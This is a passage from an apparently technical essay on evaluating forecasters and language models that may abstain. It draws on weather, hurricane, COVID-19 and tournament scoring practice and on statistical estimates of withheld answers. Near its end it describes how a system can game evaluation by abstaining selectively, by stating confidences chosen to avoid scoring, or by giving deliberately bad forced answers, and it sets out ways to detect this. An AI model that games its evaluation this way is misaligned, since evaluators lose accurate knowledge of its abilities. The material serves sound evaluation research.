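The decision to answer or abstain therefore keeps 72% of the original resolution of 0.0774. The other 0.021 came from the difference between the two withheld groups, which a user cannot tell apart because all 60 responses are "I don't know". With a cutoff at 80%, the system would withhold only the 60% group and still state different confidences for the other two, so an evaluator who counted the abstentions as a third group would find the full 0.0774.

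Random withholding has no resolution, because a and w then differ only by chance. With 100 questions, these differences produce a resolution of about 0.002 on average.

The measure has two weaknesses. Squaring hides the direction of the difference, so a system that withheld its 40 best answers and gave the other 60 would also get 0.056. A system that rarely abstains also cannot score highly, since the maximum at 98% coverage is 0.02, even if every answer is right and every abstention prevents an error. Evaluators should therefore report a and w alongside the measure.

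### When the forecaster chooses the cases

A proper score rewards honesty on each case it covers, but it gives forecasters no incentive to answer every case. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) on a question with probability q. If skipped questions drop out of the average, the forecaster can improve their expected average by skipping any question whose expected score is worse (higher) than their average so far, even when they know q exactly.

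Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* for platforms where people compete to predict world events. A forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. With corrected confidences, the example system averages 0.147, so it should skip everything between 18% and 82%. Doing so removes both of its weaker groups and lowers the average to 0.0475, after which it should answer only questions below 5% or above 95%. At that average, any forecast between 22% and 78% would worsen the score whichever way the question turned out.

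Some competitions instead average the difference between a forecaster's score and the crowd's. Hard questions then hurt a forecaster's average less, but questions that the crowd has nearly right become unattractive. If the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows that it will not happen, forecasting 0% gains only 0.05² = 0.0025 over the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to gain more than 0.05 per question, so they would protect their averages by skipping such questions.

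In these examples, the forecaster picks questions strategically but states honest probabilities on the ones that remain. That changes if the stated probability decides whether a case counts. Suppose an evaluator discards every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, and a forecaster with an average score of 0.0475 believes it has an 85% chance of getting the next question right. If it states 85%, its expected score on that question is 0.1275, which would worsen its average. It can avoid this by stating 79%, which gets the question discarded, so the score is no longer proper.

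Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, gives the example of an agency that runs a cheap automated system, A, and a more expensive system, B, which receives A's forecast before issuing its own. The agency will keep B only if B has a lower squared error for heavy rain, meaning at least 20 mm in an hour. If the agency scores the hours in which either system forecast heavy rain, B can add an hour to the sample by forecasting exactly 20 mm. This helps B whenever it calculates a lower expected squared error for 20 mm than for A's forecast, even if its best estimate is below 20 mm. If the agency scores only the hours in which A forecast heavy rain, B gains nothing by misreporting its estimate, but A can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. A language model that is free to abstain is in A's position, because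 its own output determines whether it is scored.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting cases by their outcome also breaks propriety, and here the evaluator usually does the selecting. People tend to evaluate forecasts after disasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after they failed to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate the problem it is named after. Forecasters judged only after catastrophes do best by always predicting one, so they must choose between honest forecasts and a good record.

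For the Brier score the algebra is short. Suppose a case counts w₁ times if the event happens and w₀ times if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the chance is q and states f expects a score of

$$w_1\, q\,(1-f)^2 + w_0\,(1-q)\,f^2$$

which is lowest at

$$f = \frac{w_1\, q}{w_1\, q + w_0\,(1-q)}$$

With equal weights, the best forecast is q. If disasters count ten times as much as other cases, a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 10% does best by announcing 53%. If only disasters count, w₀ is zero and the best forecast is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

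They demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated observations that follow a bell curve. One forecaster knows part of what determines each observation and uses it correctly. Another always forecasts the overall bell curve. A third, the "extremist", has the same information as the first but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The score in the table is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to the event that the observation is at or below a threshold z and adds up the results over all values of z.

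| | All cases | Largest 5% of observations | All cases, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed forecaster | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall bell curve | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases, but it scores better than the well-informed forecaster on the largest observations. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are, and it disappears if the well-informed forecaster knows nearly everything that determines them.

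Calibration checks can go wrong in the same way. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, imagines a supermarket whose forecasts of average sales are correct for every item. The forecasts will still be too high for every item that sold nothing on a given day, because expected sales are always above zero, and they will tend to be too low for that day's best sellers. Likewise, if the example system's confidences were corrected to be perfectly calibrated, its 34 wrong answers would still have an average confidence of 43%. A chatbot's confident mistakes, on their own, are therefore poor evidence that it is overconfident.

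Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and looking at the average outcome in each group, as a reliability diagram does. This still works when a system withholds answers below a confidence cutoff, although the average score becomes misleading. The 95% group is right 95% of the time whether or not the system withholds the others, so a reader can trust that point on the diagram.

Selecting on forecasts and outcomes together does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes a study of AI weather models that tried to avoid the dilemma by scoring only the points where either the forecast or the observation was extreme, an approach Taggart had already shown to fail. In the rain example, suppose neither system predicts heavy rain. If B keeps its forecast below 20 mm, the hour will count only if at least 20 mm falls, so B's best forecast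 is often 19.9 mm.

### Weighting scores instead of selecting cases

A better remedy keeps every case and gives more weight to the thresholds that matter. In the CRPS, an evaluator interested in extremes can count only the Brier scores for high values of z. The weights depend on the threshold, not the outcome, so every case is scored by the same rule. The sum is proper because every Brier score in it is proper. With this weighting, the extremist is back in last place, as the last column of the table shows.

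The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has used this approach to test whether its meteorologists could improve on automated temperature forecasts in extreme heat. They mostly relied on the automated forecasts but believed that they could do better in those conditions. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the "Black Summer" of 2019–20. The ordinary squared error did not show the improvement. A version restricted to thresholds above each station's 97th percentile, but still computed over all cases, showed that the meteorologists did better one to three days ahead. The gain was worth about one day of lead time.

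In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests using unweighted scores. But the competing forecasts in those simulations often differed across the whole range of outcomes, while the Australian meteorologists mainly changed the forecasts for extreme heat.

For forecasts that consist of a single number, Taggart splits the squared error into parts, each covering a range of thresholds and each safe from this kind of manipulation. The part for thresholds above a is

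$$S_a(f,x) = (x-a)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{x \ge a\} - (f-a)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{f \ge a\} - 2(x-f)(f-a)\,\mathbf{1}\{f \ge a\}$$

where **1**{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is a squared error, so the formula also works for a language model's confidence. Take a = 0.9, to represent users who want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. An answer given with 95% confidence then costs 0.0025 if it is right and 0.0925 if it is wrong. An answer given with less than 90% confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, because these users would ignore it and lose out only if it was correct.

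Over all 100 questions, the example system scores 0.0056, where lower is better. If it withholds its 60 less confident answers and the evaluator treats each abstention as a confidence below 90%, the score is still 0.0056. If it withholds every answer, the score rises to 0.0066. The system can no longer improve its score just by answering fewer questions, as long as the evaluator knows how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

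## How weather services score missing and withheld forecasts

Forecasts can go missing by accident, or because a forecaster looks at a case and decides not to issue one. Accidents, such as a computer run that finishes too late or a model that doesn't exist yet when the season starts, have little to do with how hard the weather is to predict. Most methods for handling gaps assume the gaps are accidental, and some give an advantage to a forecaster who chooses which cases to forecast, as a language model does when it abstains because it is unsure.

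### Fixed schedules

The simplest protection is to require a forecast every time. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, giving the storm's position and maximum wind 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. Forecasters must give a five-day position even when they have little idea where the storm will be. Since 2005, the Center has verified the original forecast even when it issues a special advisory between two regular ones, so forecasters cannot avoid being scored on a failing forecast by replacing it.

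The number of scored cases still shrinks with lead time. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists 215 Atlantic cases at 12 hours and 64 at 120 hours. The Center scores a forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both at the start and at the time the forecast was for, and many storms don't last five days. Because this rule selects cases by their outcome, the five-day average describes only long-lived storms. However, forecasters can't use the rule to avoid difficult cases.

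An AI benchmark could require an answer to every question, just as a fixed schedule requires a forecast for every period. Abstentions would then not distort its measurement of knowledge, but it could not measure how well a system decides when to abstain.

### Homogeneous comparison

The Center's forecasters consult many computer models, whose forecasts are less reliably available than the Center's own scheduled ones. To compare the models, Cangialosi and colleagues use only homogeneous comparisons, in which every model is scored on the same set of forecasts. If one model's forecast is missing for a case, they drop that case for every model. To keep the sample from shrinking too far, they include only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time.

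| Lead time | Atlantic: all official track forecasts | Atlantic: shared by all models | Eastern Pacific: all official track forecasts | Eastern Pacific: shared by all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 215 | 193 | 262 | 180 |
| 48 hours | 148 | 135 | 164 | 116 |
| 120 hours | 64 | 59 | 67 | 49 |

GDMI, the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model, was not available early in the 2025 season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The fifth was Hurricane Erick, which strengthened much faster than the Center had forecast before it struck southern Mexico. The comparison therefore cannot show whether any model would have forecast Erick better. Cangialosi and colleagues repeated the eastern Pacific track comparison without GDMI, and the official forecasts did about as well relative to the other models as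 before.

Dropping a few cases can change an average noticeably. The official 48-hour track error in the Atlantic averaged 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 cases but 49.2 over the 135 shared ones, so the 13 dropped cases must have averaged about 97. The Center's target for the year was 52, which it narrowly missed on the full set and would have met on the shared set. At 96 and 120 hours, dropping cases raised the average error because the dropped forecasts were better than average.

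These 13 cases did not look difficult by the Center's usual standard, which is the error of CLIPER5, a simple model that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms. CLIPER5's average error was 190.6 on the full set and 191.0 on the shared set. Adjusting for CLIPER5's errors would not have corrected the average, because a case of ordinary difficulty for CLIPER5 can still be very hard for the forecaster.

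Homogeneous comparison works well when cases go missing by accident, but badly when a competitor chooses which cases to skip. Suppose the system from the running example answers only its 40 most confident questions and gets 38 right. A second system answers all 100 and gets 36 of those 40 right, along with 44 of the other 60. The first system wins 95% to 90% on the shared questions, which it selected by choosing when to answer. On the full set, the second system has 80 correct answers, while the first would have had 66 if it had answered every question.

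A minimum-availability rule limits how many cases a competitor can skip, but not which ones. The two-thirds rule would exclude the example system at 40% coverage and admit it at 80%, where it still skips the 20 questions it is worst at.

Stricter rules also discard more cases as the number of competitors grows. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) compares only models that submitted at least 90% of the forecasts, and drops every case that any of them missed. If each model independently missed a random 10% of cases, about 35% of the cases would remain with ten models and about 5% with 28.

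### Pairwise comparison and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting weekly forecasts from research teams in April 2020, had this problem on a large scale because teams joined at different times and covered different states. The Hub's main measure was the weighted interval score (WIS), a proper score for forecasts given as ranges, where lower is better. Errors grow with the number of deaths, so a team that forecast mainly when deaths were low would have had a misleadingly low average score.

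The usual remedy compares models two at a time. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe the procedure. For each pair of models i and j, the evaluator divides the mean score of i by the mean score of j, using only the cases they share. The geometric mean of a model's ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, is its relative skill. Dividing by the relative skill of a baseline model B puts the baseline at 1:

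$$\theta_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M} \theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \theta_i^{*} = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_B}$$

Consider a period with equal numbers of quiet weeks and surge weeks. The baseline averages 10 in quiet weeks and 100 in surge weeks. Model X forecasts every week and averages 8 and 80. Model Y forecasts only the quiet weeks and averages 9. The raw averages, 44 for X and 9 for Y, make Y look almost five times better. The pairwise method gives X a relative score of 0.80 and Y a score of 0.90, which correctly ranks X ahead. This method keeps far more data than a fully homogeneous comparison, and epidemiologists still use it. For example, *EpiFlow* (2026) uses it to judge disease forecasts that draw on wastewater measurements.

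Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) applied it to 28 models over 79 weeks in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. To qualify, a model needed submissions in at least 47 weeks that each covered at least 25 of 51 locations (the 50 states and the whole country) and all four lead times, from one to four weeks. A team could therefore skip 71% of the week-location combinations and still qualify, though the model with the fewest forecasts had 62% as many as the baseline. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, came first with a relative score of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline after adjusting for difficulty. Changing the entry thresholds made little difference to the rankings.

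They also ranked the models separately on each forecast. A model ranked r among the n models that forecast the same quantity gets

$$1 - \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

which is 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. This removes the effect of large death counts altogether. The researchers took care with easy cases too. They left the US territories out of the overall averages because many models correctly predicted few or no deaths there, which would have flattered any team that included them.

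Pairwise comparison adjusts for cases that are hard for every model, but not for cases that are hard for one model in particular. Suppose Model Y would have scored 200 in the surge weeks, twice as bad as the baseline. By skipping those weeks it keeps its 0.90, although its error over the whole period would have been almost twice the baseline's if it had forecast every week. Bosse and colleagues advise evaluators to check which forecasts are available before scoring anything, because gaps can distort the results if they are related to performance. Gaps are nearly always related to performance when language models abstain because they are unsure.

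### Filling gaps with a reference forecast

An evaluator can also keep every case and replace each missing forecast with a reference forecast, so that the forecaster gets no skill for the cases it skips. Hurricane forecasters define skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a reference model, CLIPER5. If a model has 50% skill on half of the cases and CLIPER5 fills in the rest, the model's overall skill is 25%, as long as CLIPER5's errors are about equal in both halves.

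For the Brier score, this removes the incentive to skip hard questions. If a forecaster who believes the probability is q stays silent, and the evaluator fills in a reference probability r, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

Staying silent therefore worsens a forecaster's expected score by (r − q)² compared with an honest forecast, where r is the reference probability and q is the forecaster's own, so silence never improves the expected score. With a reference of 66%, a forecaster who is 95% sure would lose 0.084 by staying silent, and one who is 66% sure would lose nothing. Hard questions no longer worsen the average, because the reference also scores badly on them.

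A forecaster can still raise its score by withholding forecasts if its probabilities are worse than the reference. In the running example, filling in the reference forecast of 66% for the 40 questions at 80% confidence would raise the system's skill score from 0.13 to 0.20. That seems fair, since the reference is more accurate on those questions than the system's own confidence.

The method penalizes accidental gaps too heavily. On the 135 shared Atlantic cases, GDMI's average track error at 48 hours was 41.4 nautical miles, the lowest of all the models and below the Center's 49.2. If GDMI was missing in all 13 dropped cases, substituting CLIPER5 would raise its average over the 148 cases to 54.1, slightly worse than the Center's 53.4. GDMI would lose first place because it started late, which doesn't help a forecaster judge whether to trust it on the next storm.

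The Center fills gaps more gently. When a model finishes its run after the official forecast is due, the Center takes the model's previous run, up to 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. If a CLIPER5 forecast is missing from the records, the Center reruns the model after the season with the inputs that were available at the time of the forecast.

Filling in missing forecasts also requires an outcome for every case. A hurricane's path can be observed even if no one forecast it, but a language model's withheld answer can't be marked right or wrong unless the evaluator obtains the model's best guess.

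### Skipped questions in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments in which people predict world events also have an outcome for every question, and they usually let participants skip questions. Many score a skipped question as zero, on a scale where zero means doing as well as the other participants.

According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site takes a forecaster's average daily Brier score on a question, subtracts the crowd's median score and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast:

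$$\text{relative score} = (BS_{\text{own}} - BS_{\text{crowd}}) \times \text{participation rate}$$

Negative values are better. Someone who scores 0.18 against a median of 0.32 and is active on half of the days gets −0.07. The leaderboard adds up these scores over all questions, counting skipped ones as zero. Adding instead of averaging addresses one of Sempere and Lawsen's objections, because a small gain over a nearly correct crowd now improves the total. Participants cannot withdraw forecasts, which prevents them from deleting the ones that are going badly.

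The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If one person gives 80% to an event that happens and two others give 50%, the first gets +47 and the others about −23.5 each. Skipped questions score zero. A participant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, or zero if the total is negative. For someone who gains 5 points per question, answering twenty questions instead of ten doubles the total from 50 to 100 and quadruples its square.

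Before March 2024, Metaculus multiplied accuracy by coverage, which here also counts how early someone forecast:

$$\text{Take} = e^{\text{Score}} \times \text{Coverage}$$

Raising coverage from 50% to 100% doubled the Take, which had the same effect as adding 0.69 points to the Score. A participant could get much of this benefit by copying the community's forecast on every question they knew nothing about. Metaculus therefore often hid the community forecast for an initial period, and sometimes gave extra weight to coverage in that period.

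| | What happens to a skipped case | What encourages more forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | Scores 0, the same as matching the crowd's median | Gains add up over questions |
| Metaculus, current rule | Scores 0, the same as matching the average participant | The prize depends on the squared total |
| Metaculus, earlier rule | Scores 0, the same as copying the median forecast | Coverage multiplies the result |
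| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Drops out of the comparison | Minimum numbers of weeks and locations |

Scoring an unanswered question as zero is generous when the reference is other people's forecasts. A weak forecaster who answers every question honestly will probably score below zero, and could do better by answering none. If the reference is the long-term average, almost anyone can score at least zero by forecasting that average. For strong forecasters, the problem is that the ranking partly measures activity. The forum post *challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* explains that people who beat the crowd improve their rank by answering more questions and answering them early. A tournament organiser may want this, because each extra forecast helps the crowd forecast, but it makes the total score a poor measure of judgement per question.

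### Counting silence as "no event"

With warnings, silence has a meaning. If a weather service issues no flood warning, people assume that no flood is coming, and the service counts any flood that follows as a miss. There are then no gaps to fill. Two ratios describe the record:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad \text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}$$

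JWGFVR illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts, with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correctly forecast dry days. Suppose the forecaster had predicted rain only on the 60 days when it seemed most likely, and 54 of those had been wet.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 rain forecasts | 82 | 38 | 23 | 32% | 78% |
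| The 60 surest only | 54 | 6 | 51 | 10% | 51% |

The false alarm ratio improves greatly, but the forecaster now misses almost half of the rainy days. The share of correct forecasts rises from 83% to 84%, so it doesn't reveal the loss. A forecaster can also inflate the detection rate by predicting rain more often. Reporting both ratios makes either trick visible.

The same ratios apply to a language model if the "event" is that its best guess is correct. A wrong answer is a false alarm, and withholding an answer that would have been right is a miss. The last column below shows Gilbert's first measure for Finley's forecasts, which meteorologists now call the critical success index. It is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

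| Policy in the running example | Hits | False alarms | Misses | False alarm ratio | Detection rate | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 34% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Answer at 80% or above | 62 | 18 | 4 | 22.5% | 94% | 0.74 |
| Answer at 95% only | 38 | 2 | 28 | 5% | 58% | 0.56 |

The false alarm ratio is one minus selective accuracy, so reporting selective accuracy alone is like publishing a warning service's false alarms without its misses. The critical success index ranks the middle policy highest, but only because it counts a withheld correct answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. That weighting will suit some users and not others. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at airports, where a miss can be so serious that deliberately forecasting fog too often is justified.

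Cangialosi and colleagues use this index for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher detection rate and index than the models. But the comparison includes only storms that did intensify rapidly at some point, so it favours forecasters who predict rapid intensification often, which is the forecaster's dilemma.

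### Forecasts of opportunity

Some researchers want forecasters to withhold forecasts when the weather is too hard to predict. Weather several weeks ahead is usually close to unpredictable, but certain conditions, such as a strong El Niño, make it more predictable for a while. Meteorologists call predictions made under such conditions forecasts of opportunity. A system that recognises these conditions would issue a forecast when they are present and otherwise return "I don't know".

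Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, built this choice into training. Their network looks at a map of sea surface temperatures and assigns it to one of ten classes or to an eleventh, "abstain". If p is the probability it gives to the correct class and a the probability it gives to abstaining, the training loss is

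$$-\log(p + a) - \alpha \log(1 - a)$$

The first term is small when the network gets the class right or abstains. The second penalizes abstaining; without it, the network would abstain on everything. For example, if p = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the loss is 0.22 + 0.92α. During training, a controller adjusts α until the network abstains on the share of cases the user has chosen.

The maps were synthetic, so Barnes and Barnes could decide which ones were predictable. In the version modelled on El Niño, 29% of the maps had high temperatures in the equatorial eastern Pacific and kept their correct labels. Half of the others got wrong labels at random. In a second version, all the wrong labels were in two classes, and in a third, they were scattered over 5% of all maps. The researchers trained 50 networks for each setting and compared them with ordinary networks that discarded their least confident predictions.

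Accuracy rose for both kinds of network as coverage fell. At equal coverage, the best abstaining networks were up to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary ones. Using the ordinary networks' confidence to decide which forecasts to withhold gave most of the benefit of abstaining.

The companion paper, *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems* (Barnes and Barnes, 2021), covers forecasts of a quantity instead of a class. The network estimates the quantity and the uncertainty of that estimate, and abstains when the uncertainty is above a threshold. Again 29% of the cases were predictable, but the researchers shuffled the outcomes of all the others. With a fixed penalty for abstaining and no target for coverage, the network answered about 24% of cases, so it was slightly too cautious. In another test, the researchers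 damaged 30% of the input maps, and the network abstained on 30%.

For such a system, filling the gaps with the long-term average gives a sensible score, because users can fall back on that average when the system gives no forecast. It is harder to tell whether the system abstains at the right times outside a simulation. Barnes and Barnes knew that 29% of their simulated cases were predictable because they had made them that way. With real weather, 24% coverage could mean that few cases were predictable that season or that the network missed some that were.

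## Estimating how good the withheld answers would have been

Under the strictest cutoff in the running example, the system answers 40 questions and gets 38 right. If it had to answer all 100, its accuracy could be anywhere from 38% to 98%, depending on how many of the other 60 it got right.

### Abstentions as missing data

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat the withheld answers as missing data, like the replies of people who ignore a survey. Their counterfactual score is the expected score that a system would get if it had never been allowed to abstain. If the score is accuracy, and c, a and w again stand for coverage, accuracy on the answered questions and accuracy on the withheld ones, then

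$$\text{counterfactual score} = c\,a + (1-c)\,w$$

In the running example this is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.467 = 0.66. The evaluator can read c and a from the record, but not w.

The score matters when someone may use the hidden answers. In one of Choe and colleagues' examples, a company offers a free image classifier that abstains and a paid version that doesn't, and a customer wants to judge the paid version from the free one. In another, a car's software hands control back to a driver who isn't paying attention, so the software's best guess still matters.

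Estimating the score from ordinary replies requires two conditions. One is that, for any given input, the decision to abstain is unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. The condition still allows the system to abstain more on hard topics, because the evaluator can see the topic. Choe and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the evaluation data are independent of the training data, since the system then has no access to the correct labels when it decides. The condition may fail if the benchmark has leaked into the training data.

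The other condition is that abstention is partly random. For every input, the system must have a minimum probability of answering that is greater than zero. If it always abstains on questions about medieval law, its other answers can't be used to estimate how well it knows medieval law. A fixed confidence cutoff violates this condition, which is why the range in the running example is so wide. No statistical method can narrow the range without further assumptions.

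Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they may meet this condition on some questions. Moon drew five replies to each of 100 questions from each of four open models. The share of questions on which a model made the same decision all five times, either to answer or to abstain, ranged from 45% for OLMo 3 7B to 82% for OLMo 2 7B. But in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated questions on which models had abstained, and on 66% of them the models abstained in all three new attempts. Sampling a few more replies would therefore leave most of those questions without an answer.

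Choe and colleagues assume in their proof that a system's answer to a given input is fixed. But a language model that reasons differently each time may answer when its reasoning goes well and abstain when it goes badly. Estimating the quality of its withheld answers from the answers it gives would then produce an overestimate, even when both are for the same question.

### Weighting the answers that exist

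An example from Choe and colleagues shows how estimation works when the conditions hold. System A is given 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy cases correctly. It would be right on 80% of the hard ones, but it answers only a random 20% of them, so it gives 10 answers and gets 8 right. Its selective accuracy is 58/60, or 97%.

Each hard case the system answers stands for five hard cases, so the evaluator counts it five times. That gives 50 + 8 × 5 = 90 correct answers out of 100. System B is identical except that it would be right on only 60% of the hard cases. Its selective accuracy is 56/60, or 93%, and its weighted estimate is 50 + 6 × 5 = 80. The systems differ by 10 points, but their selective accuracies differ by only about 3.

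In practice the evaluator has to estimate how likely the system was to answer each case, and a small error in a low probability produces a large error in the weight. The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by combining the weights with predictions of the score:

1. Using the answered cases, fit a model that predicts the score from features of the case, such as its topic.
2. Using all cases, fit a model that predicts the probability that the system answers.
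3. Predict a score for every case, including the withheld ones, and average the predictions.
4. For each answered case, subtract the predicted score from the actual one and divide by the estimated probability of answering. Add these corrections up, divide by the number of all cases, and add the result to the average from step 3.

With m for the predicted score, e for the estimated probability of answering, s for the actual score and d = 1 for an answered case and 0 for a withheld one, the estimate is

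$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{d_i}{e_i}\,(s_i - m_i)\right]$$

Suppose the score model wrongly predicts that system A gets everything right. The average prediction is 100%, but two of the hard answers were wrong and each counts five times, so the correction lowers the estimate to 90%. Now suppose the score model is right, but the evaluator wrongly believes that the system answers 60% of both easy and hard cases. The prediction errors on the 10 hard answers cancel out, and the estimate is again 90%. Weighting alone would have given 97%. If the score model and the assumed answer rates are both wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

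Choe and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two classifiers that abstained 80% of the time near their own decision boundaries and 20% of the time elsewhere. The classifiers were 86% and 74% accurate on all cases, but 86% and 81% accurate on the cases they answered, so the measured gap was less than half the true gap. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true gap over 1,000 repetitions with 2,000 cases each. A valid interval should miss it about 5% of the time.

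| Method used to fit the models | Predicted scores only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several flexible methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

The doubly robust intervals missed the true value every time when they were built with linear models, which could not represent the abstention pattern or the scores. With flexible methods, the intervals were valid and about half as wide as those from weighting. They began to miss too often when the minimum probability of answering fell below 20%, and avoiding that is hard for a system that abstains with any consistency.

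On 5,000 real images, Choe and colleagues knew the hidden predictions, so they could check their estimates. When they compared a classifier with itself under two different abstention rules, the intervals correctly included zero. One of these tests used fixed confidence cutoffs, which violate the randomness condition. They explain that the method still worked because the two versions happened to abstain on similar images and score similarly on them. In a comparison of two different classifiers, the true gap in Brier score was 0.029 and the interval ran from 0.028 to 0.051, which is on the correct side of zero but only just includes the true value.

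### Asking again

An evaluator can ask a language model the same question again in a new conversation, where it has no memory of the first, and demand a forced answer, which is its best guess even if it is unsure. Human forecasters can't supply last year's missing forecasts this way, because they now know what happened. To force answers, Moon instructed the system never to abstain and to guess if unsure, with abstentions scored as incorrect. With forced answers on all questions, the evaluator no longer needs to assume that the system abstains at random.

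In results so far, withheld answers have ranged from nearly worthless to quite good. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer from search results was right on 54% of the questions it answered. When it was forced to answer the questions it had declined, it was right on only 11% of them.

For GPT-4o the gap seems much smaller. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), it answered 1,000 four-choice factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. If it was equally accurate on those remaining questions when it had to answer them, it would have been right on about 60% of the withheld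 ones.

The quality of withheld answers also depends on how cautious the system is. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models trained on mathematics problems with different penalties for errors. Another model, trained without a penalty, solved a third of the problems withheld by the model with a penalty of 1 point, and 75% of those withheld by the model with a penalty of 10. These figures show how hard the withheld problems were, but the cautious models might have done better or worse on them.

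Chance can also make withheld answers look better than they are. Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers, and three models abstained on about a third of them. Without the option, the models got about 66% of those questions right, and Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered. But random guessing would get about 50% right, so a model that could solve only 32% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would also get about 66%.

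### Auditing a random sample

An evaluator can force answers to a random sample of the abstentions instead of all of them. In the running example, suppose the evaluator picks 20 of the 60 abstentions at random, demands answers and finds 9 of them right. Each audited answer represents three abstentions, so the estimate is 38 + 9 × 3 = 65 correct answers out of 100, close to the true 66. The evaluator chose the sampling rate, so it doesn't have to be estimated. On a benchmark with 6,000 abstentions among 10,000 questions, an audit of 400 would usually estimate w to within 5 percentage points and the counterfactual accuracy to within 3.

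The audit should come after the system has abstained, so that its decision to abstain cannot depend on which abstentions the evaluator will check. Choe and colleagues propose a similar rule for regulators, requiring vendors to reveal an agreed share of their withheld predictions. They cite a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash. They argue that these handovers made the system's safety record look better.

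A system may also guess carelessly when forced, and some scores reward it for doing so. Choe and colleagues discuss an older measure by Condessa and colleagues that adds the share of all cases answered correctly to the share withheld that would have been answered wrongly. In the weighting example, B scores 0.72 on this measure and A scores 0.66, because B's withheld answers are worse. A developer who knows that the evaluator will use forced answers to judge whether abstentions were justified therefore has a reason to want bad forced answers. The counterfactual score instead rewards good withheld answers.

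An evaluator can look for signs of this. On multiple-choice questions, forced answers that are clearly worse than chance suggest that the system is avoiding answers it knows. The model's written reasoning may also contain the withheld answer. Ling and colleagues ran a separate classifier on the reasoning behind their models' abstentions and found that in 41% of cases the model had reached the correct conclusion before replying "Unknown".

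### Answers that change between prompts

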